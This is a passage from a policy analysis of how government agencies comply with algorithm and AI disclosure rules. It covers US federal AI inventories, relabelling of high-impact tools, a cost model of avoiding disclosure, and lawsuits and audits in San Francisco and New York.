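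Federal rules also now require agencies to find out less about their tools. The 2024 White House memorandum explicitly required agencies to assess whether a tool performed differently for different demographic groups. The 2025 version still requires impact assessments but omits that requirement. An agency could complete an assessment without checking whether a facial recognition app makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another.

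Risk labels are open to dispute too. Homeland Security's reason for not rating ELITE high-impact is that officers review its leads. This reasoning rests on what *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls a fallacy.

Agencies can also change a tool's label after publication. In an update to the inventory dated 12 June 2026, Customs and Border Protection downgraded its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool from high-impact. FedScoop found that the agency had given no justification and had erased its earlier answers about risk management. Because agencies must provide those answers only for high-impact AI, a check for blank fields might not flag their removal, and readers could see it only by comparing the two versions.

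In an October 2026 article in the legal journal *Just Security*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford accused the department of missing even the administration's minimal standards. More broadly, they argued that the inventory did not give the public enough detail to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

GAO's February finding that the inventory contained the required information does not refute them, partly because it came before the June changes. But uninformative entries do not necessarily break the rules. If GAO was right, the department did not have to publish an error rate for Mobile Fortify, so the omission is more a weakness of the federal requirements than a breach. The unexplained downgrade is better evidence of a breach because OMB requires a written justification, though the agency may have written one without publishing it.

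### Why exposed cases give no rate

These cases prove that agencies leave out important tools, but they don't show how often. Reporters rarely write about a tool that an agency disclosed properly, and nobody has counted how many tools reporters checked without finding a problem. If reporters exposed 10 omissions among 500 tools covered by the rules, agencies would have disclosed at most 98% of those tools. The share could be much lower if reporters had examined only a few of the other 490.

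Exposed cases also over-represent police and immigration tools. Arrests produce incident reports and court records, and people who face prison or deportation have strong reasons to ask how officers found them. Project NOLA was also easier to investigate than a more discreet supplier would have been, because it advertised its successful matches on Facebook.

Reporters can miss some tools. In 2025 CalMatters named COMPAS and the Thomson Reuters software, both already controversial, as possible omissions from California's disclosures. It did not name Proctorio or the Turnitin detector, although both can contribute to a finding that a student cheated. Those two became public through the state's second survey, which relied on agencies to report their own systems.

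Undisclosed tools can also stay hidden for years. New Orleans police received live alerts for about two years before the Post's investigation, so a lack of recent scandals is poor evidence that agencies now disclose more.

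## Why agencies disclose, delay or avoid disclosure

An agency may leave a tool off a public list because nobody there realised the rule covered it, or because somebody wanted to keep it secret. The list alone doesn't show which, so researchers have tried to find out by interviewing officials and comparing how different agencies handled the same requirement.

The interview studies are mostly small, and the interviewees volunteered. Officials will also admit more readily to being short of staff than to hoping nobody would notice a missing disclosure. The studies can therefore show that a cause exists but not how common it is, and they probably understate deliberate avoidance.

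The evidence supports six causes, which differ in how much choice the agency had.

| Cause | Inability or choice? | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definitions | Inability, until someone settles the question | Whether the agency asks for a ruling and follows it |
| Too few staff | Inability for the team, choice for whoever sets its budget | Whether the agency's other paperwork is also late |
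| Turnover | Inability | Whether the gaps begin when people leave |
| Vendor secrecy | Choice before the agency signs the contract, inability afterwards | Whether the agency asked for the information when buying |
| Fear of exposing methods | Choice, sometimes a lawful one | Whether the agency files a confidential version |
| Avoiding the duties of a high-risk label | Choice | Whether the label changes while the tool stays the same |

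### Two departments and one technology

Since 2002, American federal agencies have had to write a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy a system that holds personal data. The assessment should identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and explain the final design. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two departments assessed RFID chips, which a nearby device can read by radio. The State Department wanted to put the chips in passports, and Homeland Security wanted to put them in the forms that foreign visitors carry.

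The State Department's assessment was seven paragraphs long and did not mention RFID or its risks. Officials had been discussing the risk that strangers might read the chips without the holder's knowledge since January 2003, but the department did not order tests until February 2005, after it had finished the assessment. Homeland Security's two assessments ran to more than 40 pages and described each threat and its countermeasure.

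Bamberger and Mulligan offer three explanations for the difference. First, the law that created Homeland Security also gave it a privacy officer. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the first person to hold the job, reported directly to the secretary and prevented the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments. Second, she hired lawyers and technologists with privacy experience and placed some of them in the department's operating units. Third, she helped create an outside advisory committee that examined the department's plans.

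The State Department also had some experienced privacy staff, but they lacked her authority, and knowing how to write a good assessment was evidently not enough without it. The department's senior official responsible for privacy was the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties.

Two cases are too few to show which of the three explanations mattered most. The study used documents and interviews with two former privacy officials, including O'Connor Kelly, so it may give her office too much credit.

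A strong privacy office could produce an exemplary assessment for a prominent programme while the rest of its department lagged behind. In fiscal year 2006, Homeland Security had no compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its systems, an impossible figure that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to differences in terminology.

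The problem continued after the study. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wrote in its *Comments to OMB* (2024) that over the previous decade it had found numerous missing assessments at Homeland Security, the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and other agencies.

### Officials who do not recognise an algorithm

*Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examines Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and surveys similar efforts in five other cities. In notable cases, government employees did not realise that tools the ordinance regulated relied on algorithms or machine learning. An official may well think of a licence plate reader as a camera, for example, although it needs software to read the plate number from the image.

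The mistake did little harm in Seattle because the ordinance regulates surveillance technology whether or not it uses an algorithm. Under a rule that covers only algorithms or AI, an employee who made the same mistake could leave the tool off the list in good faith.

British police had similar trouble with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard while it was still a voluntary pilot. For *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from commercial ones in early 2022. The interviewees agreed that the standard's scope was unclear. They could not tell whether it covered tools for personnel or maintenance, whether it applied to tools already in use, or how much detail to give.

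Officials elsewhere report the same difficulty. Van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues studied six public organisations in *Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers* (2024) and concluded that a lack of government guidance made registers harder to set up. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on interviews with technologists from eight US agencies and notes that some offices are unsure what to report in the AI inventory.

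An agency can list a tool despite uncertainty. Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers* reports that French officials found it helpful to start by asking agencies what decisions they make. Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance at the Dutch competition and consumer regulator ACM, advises other agencies to start listing and not to "get stuck on definitions for too long" (NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website). Uncertainty is also a poor excuse once an overseer has given an answer. New York's police kept grouping technologies under shared policies for more than three years after their inspector general objected.

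### Shortages of staff

Canadian departments had published only five algorithmic impact assessments in the first years of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, an undated consultation draft by Treasury Board staff members Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, offers three explanations. The directive applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought since April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some departments may not have known about the directive.

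The first reason concerns the directive's scope, so it implies no breach. The other two imply that departments were unable to comply. The draft did not test any of these reasons, for example by asking departments which systems they had launched, and it did not address whether some departments had knowingly ignored the directive.

Staffing is a plausible cause in San Francisco, where one employee handled the whole city's surveillance policies, and turnover is a well-documented cause at the Small Business Administration. The evidence is less direct for the federal government as a whole. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reports that agencies' published AI plans name a lack of skilled staff as a barrier to using AI, rather than to disclosing it. Brookings found that agencies had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise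 since the start of 2025, but it could not establish how many recent hires had left.

A comparison of successive inventories suggests that what an agency discloses depends heavily on who compiles its entries. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,332 AI uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories, then examined the 485 for which agencies had to state in both years whether personal information was used.

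Of these, 102 gained an answer in 2025, including 100 at the Justice Department, which had left the question blank the year before. Another 90 lost their answer, including 76 at Veterans Affairs, which left it blank for every use it listed. A change in how Veterans Affairs' central office filled in the form is a more likely explanation than 76 separate decisions to hide something, though outsiders can't tell whether that change was an oversight or a policy.

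### Secrets of vendors and investigators

An agency can't disclose information that its vendor won't reveal. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 fact sheets that AI vendors completed for American state and local governments. Each has 23 open-ended questions, including some on training data and performance. The study also draws on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

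The researchers gave 22 of the 39 sheets the lowest of three scores for training data. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results. Vendors worried about legal risk and about helping competitors, and many treated the sheet, which anyone might read, as an advertisement.

Agencies can decide what information to demand from vendors before they sign a contract. Canada's directive requires departments to secure access to a vendor's software, while the American fact sheets were voluntary. Some officials didn't want technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming," and wanted to know only whether a product would solve the problem. Others lacked the expertise to interpret technical answers, so a fuller fact sheet would not have helped them much.

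Secrecy about investigative methods is more clearly a choice. The British police interviewees wanted to protect their tradecraft, and Zilka and colleagues recommended suitable exemptions from disclosure. One police interviewee warned that forces would interpret exemptions differently from one another, as they already did with freedom of information requests. The interviewees probably favoured transparency more than most of their colleagues did, since they had volunteered for a study of it.

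For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands who either compiled algorithm registers or might use them to hold agencies to account, and analysed 33 policy documents. Public organisations were selective about what they disclosed. The watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful.

### Avoiding the high-impact label

The Netherlands Court of Audit warned that agencies have an incentive to avoid high-risk labels and the duties they bring. Researchers can look for the effects of this incentive in the American inventories.

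Das and colleagues found 272 uses that agencies had labelled "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" in 2024, the categories that came before "high-impact" AI. In 2025, agencies labelled 228 of them (84%) high-impact. They put 16 in a class for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency considers not to be, which they had to justify on the form. They labelled the other 28 "not high-impact", which the form did not require them to justify, and gave no reason for 18 of these.

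When agencies gave reasons, they often reused the same wording. The 109 written justifications in the presumed-but-not class contained only 69 distinct texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence, a restatement of OMB's definition, for all 32 of its entries. One of those entries was for LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department described identically in both years.

Brookings matched the inventories more strictly, by agency and name, and got a similar result. Agencies kept the high-impact label for 85% of the uses they had flagged in 2024 and downgraded 32. For more than half of the 32, they argued that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

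These moves could be avoidance, but there are other explanations. The rules changed between the two inventories, so some officials may have reread the definition and honestly reached a different answer. Offices within the Justice Department also disagreed about PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending and which the department listed twice in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not, which looks more like confusion than a departmental strategy. The administration also kept the label on five uses out of six, which it probably would not have done if it were determined to escape the safeguards.

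An agency can also avoid a safeguard openly by approving a waiver. FedScoop found about 20 agency compliance plans in autumn 2025, and no agency confirmed in its plan that it had approved one. Relabelling a tool removes the need for a waiver, but agencies also had little reason to seek waivers at that point, because the safeguards did not become binding until April 2026.

### Does human review lower the impact?

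Homeland Security has kept ELITE and several other tools out of the high-impact class on the grounds that officers review their output. OMB's definition of the class covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. The department argues that if a tool only produces a lead and an officer decides what to do about it, the officer's judgment is the basis for the decision and the tool falls outside the definition. In one entry, the department wrote that the results "cannot be utilized as a determining factor for any enforcement action".

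According to FedScoop, OMB told agencies to assess an AI's output and risks whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a human reviewer alone can't justify a lower label. The definition also refers to "a" principal basis, which allows a decision to have more than one.

Froude objects that an output shapes the decision of the person who reads it. Her main example is a border surveillance tower that detects what are likely to be people and alerts agents. Homeland Security argues that the tower's AI only alerts agents that something is there. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Das and colleagues make a similar point about tools that sort cases. An official may decide every case that such a tool flags, but the tool has already determined which cases get a close look.

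The best reply is that "principal" must exclude some outputs. If every output that directs an officer's attention counted, a motion sensor with basic image recognition would need the same safeguards as a system that denies people benefits. Agencies would spread their testing over hundreds of minor tools and do it less well. In the tower example, an agent who arrives at the spot can see whether anyone is there and act on that.

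The reply works when the officer can check the output against independent evidence before anyone is affected. It is much less convincing for facial recognition, where the officer compares a pair of photographs that the software selected. It is also weak for ELITE if officers can check an address only by going to the door, because the visit itself affects people.

The department could provide better evidence by publishing how often reviewers reject a tool's leads. If they rejected three in ten, the review would clearly matter. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, because officers might be deferring to the tool or the tool might be accurate. Das and colleagues found that inventory entries often named who could review an output but rarely explained how that person weighed it against other evidence.

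### A simple model of the choice

The causes that involve choice fit a simple cost model. Let C be the cost of complying and B the benefit that the agency itself gets from doing so. Let p be the chance that someone discovers avoidance, and L the agency's loss if they do. The agency complies when

C − B < p × L

Suppose an agency would need 400 staff hours to document a tool and apply the required safeguards, and would gain nothing from it. If it were caught avoiding the rule, it would spend 500 hours on hearings, press inquiries and corrections. With a 5% chance of discovery, avoidance would take an expected 0.05 × 500 = 25 hours. Compliance would save time only if the chance of discovery exceeded 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. For compliance to save time at a 5% chance, the agency would have to spend more than 8,000 hours dealing with discovery.

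The result changes if the agency can comply with part of the rule. If listing the tool takes 5 of the 400 hours and the other 395 go to safeguards required only for high-impact AI, listing is worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 1%, but accepting the high-impact label is worthwhile only above 79%. With a 5% chance of discovery, the agency would list the tool and give it a lower label.

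The model applies only when officials choose whether to disclose. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service did not know that the identity-checking company ID.me used AI, so they never weighed disclosing it against not disclosing it. A higher penalty might have led them to search harder, but asking the company about AI in the contract would have taken less effort.

It also treats the agency as one person, when in practice the employee who spends the 400 hours is rarely the one who answers to legislators if something goes wrong. This is partly why O'Connor Kelly's position at Homeland Security mattered. Her office's job was to produce good assessments, even if they were a burden for the programmes that had to supply the information.

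### Agencies that disclose without a penalty

If there is no penalty, L is zero and the model predicts that an agency will disclose only when its own benefit exceeds the cost. Some agencies seem to benefit. ACM had 15 algorithms in the Dutch national register after almost two years, and Spijker told NL Digital Government that registering them had given the regulator a clearer understanding of the algorithms it used. One of the British police interviewees thought that early feedback on a proposed tool could "save a lot of hard work".

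Amsterdam merged its own algorithm register into the national one in January 2025, which reduced the city's management costs (NL Digital Government).

Homeland Security's RFID assessments are harder to explain. White House guidance let agencies decide whether to write a privacy assessment when the data concerned foreigners, and no one had yet challenged an assessment in court. But the department still faced political criticism, which harms an agency even when the law sets no penalty. In December 2003, Senator Joseph Lieberman publicly accused it of violating the assessment requirement in the same visitor programme, and the first assessment followed early in 2004.

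Canada's rules allow consequences ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals. Five assessments were published even though, according to Bitar and colleagues, the Treasury Board Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive.

These examples fit the model but are not strong evidence for it. Nobody measured the benefits in hours, and if researchers infer a large benefit whenever an agency discloses, no case could contradict the model. ACM's interview also appeared on a government site that promotes the register. Officials may follow a rule just because it is a rule, which fits the model only if that motive is counted as a benefit.

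The high-impact labels are a slightly better test. With the invented numbers above, an agency would lower every label it could, yet American agencies kept about 84% of their high-impact labels. One possible reason is that they could keep a label without doing all the work it required, at least for now. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

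### Symbolic compliance

An agency can also file a document that meets the formal requirement and does little else. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea of symbolic compliance by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do. Many created equal opportunity offices and written policies, which showed commitment whether or not they changed who got hired and promoted. Other employers copied them, and courts came to treat these offices and policies as evidence of compliance.

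An agency can end up with an ineffective disclosure policy even if everyone involved is honest. The staff who write the policy may believe in it, and the people who check compliance find it much easier to confirm that the policy exists than to find out whether it works.

The cost model shows why stricter checks on filing can make symbolic compliance more attractive. Suppose an auditor has a 90% chance of noticing a missing document but only a 5% chance of noticing that a document lacks substance. Suppose also that a thin document takes 40 hours to write, and that the agency still loses 500 hours if the auditor notices either problem.

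| Option | Hours of work | Expected loss in hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Thin document | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| No document | 0 | 450 | 450 |

The auditor's chance of noticing a missing document is now above the 80% threshold, so full compliance is better for the agency than filing nothing. But filing a thin document is far better for the agency than either. The auditor would have to read the documents as well as count them to change the agency's choice.

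The Justice Department's single sentence for 32 different tools is a likely example, although the same reason could be correct for similar tools. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that Dutch registers were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations themselves but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. Compiling an entry may make the people who write it more disciplined, even if no outsider finds it useful.

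Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about future rules for private firms. Impact assessments have two goals: to make developers consider harms early enough to prevent them, and to leave a record policymakers can learn from. Only developers have the necessary information, so the rules depend on their cooperation. Selbst expects firms to use the discretion this gives them to avoid liability and protect profits, which will undermine the first goal in the short term. The second goal can still be met because records are useful even when compliance is incomplete.

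Bamberger and Mulligan argue that a government agency puts its main mission, such as security, ahead of secondary duties such as privacy. This motive is comparable to a company's pursuit of profit, so Selbst's first prediction probably applies to agencies too.

The federal inventories partly support the second prediction. Although incomplete, they allowed Das and colleagues to find the 44 uses that had left the top category. But each inventory replaces the previous one, and many entries have no permanent identifier, so the researchers had to match uses by title and description and review doubtful pairs by hand. Policymakers can learn from such a record only if its earlier versions are kept.

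Selbst also hopes that assessments will gradually change the culture of the organisations that write them. Environmental law provides a precedent. Many federal agencies at first resisted the environmental impact statements that Congress required from 1970, but later treated them as a normal part of their work. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the change to pressure from a White House council, which issued increasingly detailed instructions, and from courts, which halted projects whose statements fell short.

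## Enforcement and what follows a breach

American courts halted projects with inadequate environmental impact statements, but most rules on algorithmic tools don't give courts that power. Sometimes nobody has the power to respond to a breach, and otherwise the consequences depend on who does.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | In San Francisco, people affected by a breach, after giving the city 30 days' notice | The city won one case, and another was still open in autumn 2025 |
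| Recommendation | Auditors, such as New York's inspector general and GAO | Routine, with 32 on the POST Act in three reports |
| Block on money or purchases | Legislators and contracting offices | One delay in funding for licence plate readers, and no known count of blocked purchases |
| Order to stop using a tool | A court, a department head or, under federal rules, the agency itself | The New Orleans police chief paused live facial recognition alerts |
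| None | Nobody | Australia sets no penalty for a missing transparency statement |

San Francisco's contracting office could stop a breach before it happens. Before a department starts buying technology, it must certify to the office that it has answered the screening questions on surveillance. But the office relies on the department's answers, and there is little public record of purchases that never go ahead. Legislators can also withhold money. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Connie Chan, who chairs the Board of Supervisors' budget committee, at first delayed funding for licence plate readers and later praised them. She does not seem to have delayed the funding because a document was missing.

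### A lawsuit over borrowed cameras

In May and June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, San Francisco police gained access to the cameras of the Union Square Business Improvement District, a local business group. Activists sued the city that year with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The activists wanted a court to order the city to enforce its surveillance ordinance against the police, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco (Illegal Surveillance)*.

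In its brief, the City and County of San Francisco (2021) relied on the ordinance's grace period for older technology that does not yet have a policy. The city also noted that the Board had not yet enacted a policy on police use of other organisations' cameras. EFF (2021), for the plaintiffs, replied that the grace period was limited and that the city had raised it at the last minute as its only defence.

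The Voice of San Francisco reports that the court threw out the case and the plaintiffs lost again on appeal. If the grace period was the city's only defence, the courts presumably accepted it. In that case, the longer the city takes to write a policy for an older tool, the longer the police can use the tool with little risk of losing a lawsuit over it.

### A lawsuit over late policies

In the next case, Secure Justice, a nonprofit that campaigns for civilian oversight of surveillance, wrote to the police department in June 2023. It alleged that the department had broken the law by not submitting use policies and impact reports to the Board on time.

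The city then had 30 days to correct the problem. A department could perhaps submit a late policy in that time but could not get it approved, because it must post the documents at least 30 days before the Board first considers them. The police also had many tools without policies, and one employee worked on the ordinance for the whole city.

Secure Justice began legal action in July 2024, 13 months after its letter. By then its complaints went beyond lateness. The Voice of San Francisco lists claims that the police used unapproved technology, left information out of their paperwork, used other agencies' equipment to evade the law and broke the city's ban on facial recognition. The case was ongoing in autumn 2025.

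In October 2025, after both the letter and the lawsuit, the San Francisco Controller's Office reported that 31 older technologies still had no approved policy. The Board had amended the rule in December 2024, five months after the legal action began, replacing the missed deadline with a requirement to report on the backlog every six months. A court could still find that the police had missed the old deadline, but it would have less reason to order them to meet it.

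Secure Justice's director, Brian Hofer, also sued Oakland in 2021 over missing use policies and audits. It is unclear how that lawsuit ended or what it changed, so the case doesn't show whether lawsuits are an effective remedy.

In a newer case, the local ACLU and the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans have asked a state judge to end San Diego's contracts for licence plate readers and have the cameras removed, according to Daylight San Diego's *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego* (2026).

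### Who pays for a lawsuit

San Francisco's ordinance lets people who win a case recover their legal fees from the city. In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill to repeal this provision. Dorsey said that advocates had written it and stood to profit from it, and that baseless suits had already cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Only winning plaintiffs can recover fees, and the city won the Union Square case, so most of the money Dorsey complained about probably went on the city's own defence. Repeal could save money in future by discouraging lawsuits, but it would discourage good cases as well as bad ones, because few residents can afford a lawyer to get a policy published.

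EFF defended the right to sue by noting that the city spent roughly $70 million between 2010 and 2023 to settle suits over police misconduct, and it called these payments compensation for injury. The suits ranged from shootings to wrongful firings, so they are weak evidence of the value of suing over surveillance policies. EFF argued more convincingly that officials who oversee other officials rarely have enough resources to do it well, as with San Francisco's single employee.

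Under San Francisco's surveillance ordinance, the Fire Department submitted a report on its drones that was one sentence long. *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (48 Hills, 2025) was therefore too generous in calling the ordinance a success because supervisors get a report on new surveillance technology every year and the public can see who is watching.

### Accepting a recommendation and acting on it

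An auditor's recommendations are not binding, so an agency can accept them and then do nothing. The New York police accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations the inspector general issued in 2024, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2025). Only 17 of the 24 concerned the POST Act, and the police accepted 15 of those. The other seven were about a unit set up to deal with quality-of-life complaints.

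Seven of the 17 recommendations came from the May 2024 report on Digidog and other new tools. By the end of that year, the police had accepted five of the seven but fully implemented none. They had partly implemented one by adding information about StarChase, a vehicle tracker, to their policy on GPS devices. They had agreed to write a separate policy for Digidog but had not published it.

Two of the other recommendations the police had accepted had not yet required them to do anything. One was about what to disclose if they used the K5 security robot again, and they had not used it since the report. The other was about how to group technologies in future policies, and they had issued no new grouped policies.

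The police had kept at least some of their promises, fully implementing 12 of the 17 by February 2026, but the City Council had changed the law in the meantime.

Even when a recommendation is marked "implemented", the department may only have changed a document. In 2023 the inspector general recommended that the police notify parents when they add a child to their database of alleged gang members. The police wrote clear instructions for this, and the inspector general marked the recommendation as implemented. Officers then added children without sending any notifications, so the inspector general downgraded the recommendation to "accepted in principle".

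The inspector general's commissioner said that the police had accepted or implemented nearly 70% of the office's recommendations since 2015. They had fully implemented 120 of the 238 recommendations (50%) and had only accepted or partly implemented another 46. Most of the 238 were unrelated to surveillance technology.

GAO also publishes the status of its recommendations and what each agency has done about them. Its 2023 audit of AI at large agencies made 35 recommendations. Agencies had agreed with 18 of the first 23, but by the summer of 2024 GAO had closed only two of those 18, both after the federal personnel office published a memorandum on staff rotation programmes. GAO had also closed a recommendation that OMB had rejected, because a new executive order did what GAO wanted.

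By then, agreement had made little visible difference. But only about eight months had passed since the audit, and several agencies had planned to finish the work around the end of 2024.

San Francisco's Controller follows up on recommendations every six months. When the October 2025 audit came out, the city had completed one of the six recommendations. That one only required the City Administrator to designate an oversight body in writing. Four others, which required staff, guidance or analysis, were still open, and the Board had rejected the sixth.

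### New York writes recommendations into law

The New York police at first rejected the inspector general's 2022 request for an itemised list of their surveillance technologies. By the end of 2024, they had only discussed regular updates internally.

On 10 April 2025 the City Council passed Intro 168, a bill on what the police must report to the Department of Investigation. The police have since supplied the list.

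A companion bill, Intro 480, dealt with the impact and use policies. S.T.O.P.'s *Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act* gives the date Intro 168 passed but not the outcome of Intro 480. Intro 480 almost certainly became law too, because the inspector general credited the amended act with many of the changes the police made to their policies in February 2026, and Intro 168, which dealt with reports to the inspector general, would not have required most of them.

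The two bills put nine of the inspector general's recommendations into effect, according to S.T.O.P., which campaigned for both. The audits mattered mainly because they gave the Council specific rules to write into law. Without the Council, the police could have kept rejecting the recommendations.

### San Francisco loosens its law

San Francisco's law became less demanding over the same period. Mayor London Breed had publicly expressed frustration with it. According to the ACLU of Northern California, Breed withdrew an early ballot measure that would have made large exceptions to the law after the ACLU and 35 community groups campaigned against the measure. But in March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which relaxed the rules for the police. The Board's December 2024 amendment then reduced the paperwork for every department.

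| Subject | Original rule | Rule after the 2024 changes |
|---|---|---|
| New police technology | Board approves a policy before use | Police may use it for a year before submitting a policy, and then until the Board decides |
| Police cameras in public places | Board approves a policy | Police chief authorises them |
| Police body-worn cameras, and drones for vehicle pursuits | Board approves a policy | No policy required |
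| Reports on use | One per technology every year | One per department every two years |

The Board went further in July 2026, when it voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that changed many parts of the city code (Mission Local, 2026). Objectors said that this was too much for a single vote and that the ordinance altered reporting requirements on surveillance. City lawyers had worked with a Stanford University lab that used AI to find redundant passages in the code.

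Before the vote, Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that the bill would require the Controller to audit surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The 2021 and 2025 audits were already four years apart, so the change may make less difference in practice than on paper. But the bill would allow the Controller to go five years without checking whether departments follow their policies.

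#### The case for loosening

The main argument for a looser law is that the old one wasted effort. The Controller's audit cited low-risk tools, such as people counters, and steps that duplicated the normal process for passing a city law.

The new reporting schedule should save a lot of work. The city had 53 approved policies in August 2024. If each covered one technology, departments had to file 53 reports a year. If the 22 departments that had approved policies in late 2023 each file one combined report every two years, the average falls to 11 a year. Supervisors and their staff might read 11 reports more carefully than 53, if the combined reports still cover each technology separately.

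#### The case against

Proposition E exempted police tools regardless of risk, so the argument about wasted effort does not justify it. Police can now use facial recognition on a drone in a vehicle pursuit without an approved policy, while a people counter still needs one. The Controller's auditors warned that exemptions for criminal justice departments increase the risk of abuses such as profiling people by race or religion.

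The police can also keep using a tool after the one-year trial period until the Board approves or rejects a policy for it. The city's similar rule for older technology has allowed a backlog to last more than five years. The police must submit a policy for a new tool after a year, but a deadline for the older tools did not prevent that backlog.

Supporters could reply that voters chose this trade-off to make the police more effective. That is a good reason for the city to follow Proposition E, but it does not address the auditors' point about risk. Proposition E also makes compliance harder to interpret. A police department that uses a new camera system without a policy would have been in breach in 2023 but is compliant now, so the number of breaches could fall even if the police change nothing.

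### A waiver for any rule

The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive allows the chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that the directive took effect in September and that the department quietly released it in early October.

A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The officer therefore should not be able to use one to avoid OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI, which have their own waiver process. But the officer can waive the department's own additional rules, such as its ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of people.

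| | OMB waiver | Homeland Security waiver |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A minimum practice, for a particular use of AI | Any requirement in the department's directive |
| Justification | Written finding that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | Must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy |
| Notice | Report to OMB within 30 days, and a public summary | None to Congress or the public, according to a critic |

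Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Wilkinson, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Bowman also objected that the waivers have no expiry date and that the privacy and civil rights offices do not review them. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, expects that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

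When the department rewrites a directive, outsiders can compare the new text with the old one, as Wilkinson did, but a waiver might leave nothing to compare. That difference matters even though the department could argue that it wrote these rules and could repeal them at any time.

The directive's ban on large-scale monitoring could soon apply to a contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September 2026. The $125 million contract is for services that could be used to monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud before it happens. ICE said it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. But the directive bans only "improper" monitoring, so ICE may decide that it does not need a waiver. Wilkinson does not report that the officer has granted any waivers so far.

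### Do stronger remedies go with better compliance?

Among four governments with fairly good evidence, those with stronger remedies do not have consistently better compliance records. This suggests that penalties are not the main reason agencies comply.

| Government | Strongest remedy for a breach | Record of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Lawsuits by affected people | 31 older technologies without a policy; all 12 reports in the audit sample on time |
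| Canada (federal) | Discipline, including financial penalties for individuals | Five impact assessments in the first years, and no disciplinary action |
| New York (police) | Inspector general's recommendations | Policies issued for 36 categories of technology, but too vague for a full audit |
| Australia (federal) | None | Probably at least 75% of the required transparency statements published by late 2025 |

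Australia has the weakest remedy and perhaps the best publication rate, but it also requires the least of its agencies. An Australian agency can copy most of its statement from a template, while a San Francisco department has to describe each tool in detail and win the Board's approval. The San Francisco law also has more requirements that a department can breach, and a city auditor looks for breaches. Governments may also adopt strong remedies because they expect their agencies to resist, which would make those remedies look ineffective.

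Four cases with such different rules are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The evidence on lawsuits is especially limited. San Francisco won the only completed lawsuit there, so nobody has seen how its departments would behave after a loss. Canada's penalty has never been used, so it may have little effect on what departments expect.

Comparing one government before and after a change in its rules avoids some of these problems. The New York police are now credited with implementing 18 recommendations on the POST Act, but they had fully implemented none of them before the Council amended the law. The amended law made the requirements more specific, and the improvement that followed suggests that clear duties can improve compliance even when an inspector general still has to rely on persuasion. But this is one police department, and political pressure on it may have increased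 at the same time.

If San Francisco repealed its rule on legal fees, researchers could make a second comparison by checking whether departments submitted policies more slowly once a lawsuit was less likely. Audits happen only every five years, so the researchers would have to collect much of the evidence themselves.

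## Whether disclosure changes what agencies deploy

A disclosure rule changes what an agency deploys if it leads the agency to reject, withdraw, restrict or redesign a tool. But agencies also drop tools because they cost too much, work badly or anger voters. A withdrawal is therefore evidence of an effect only if the agency would probably have kept the tool without the rule.

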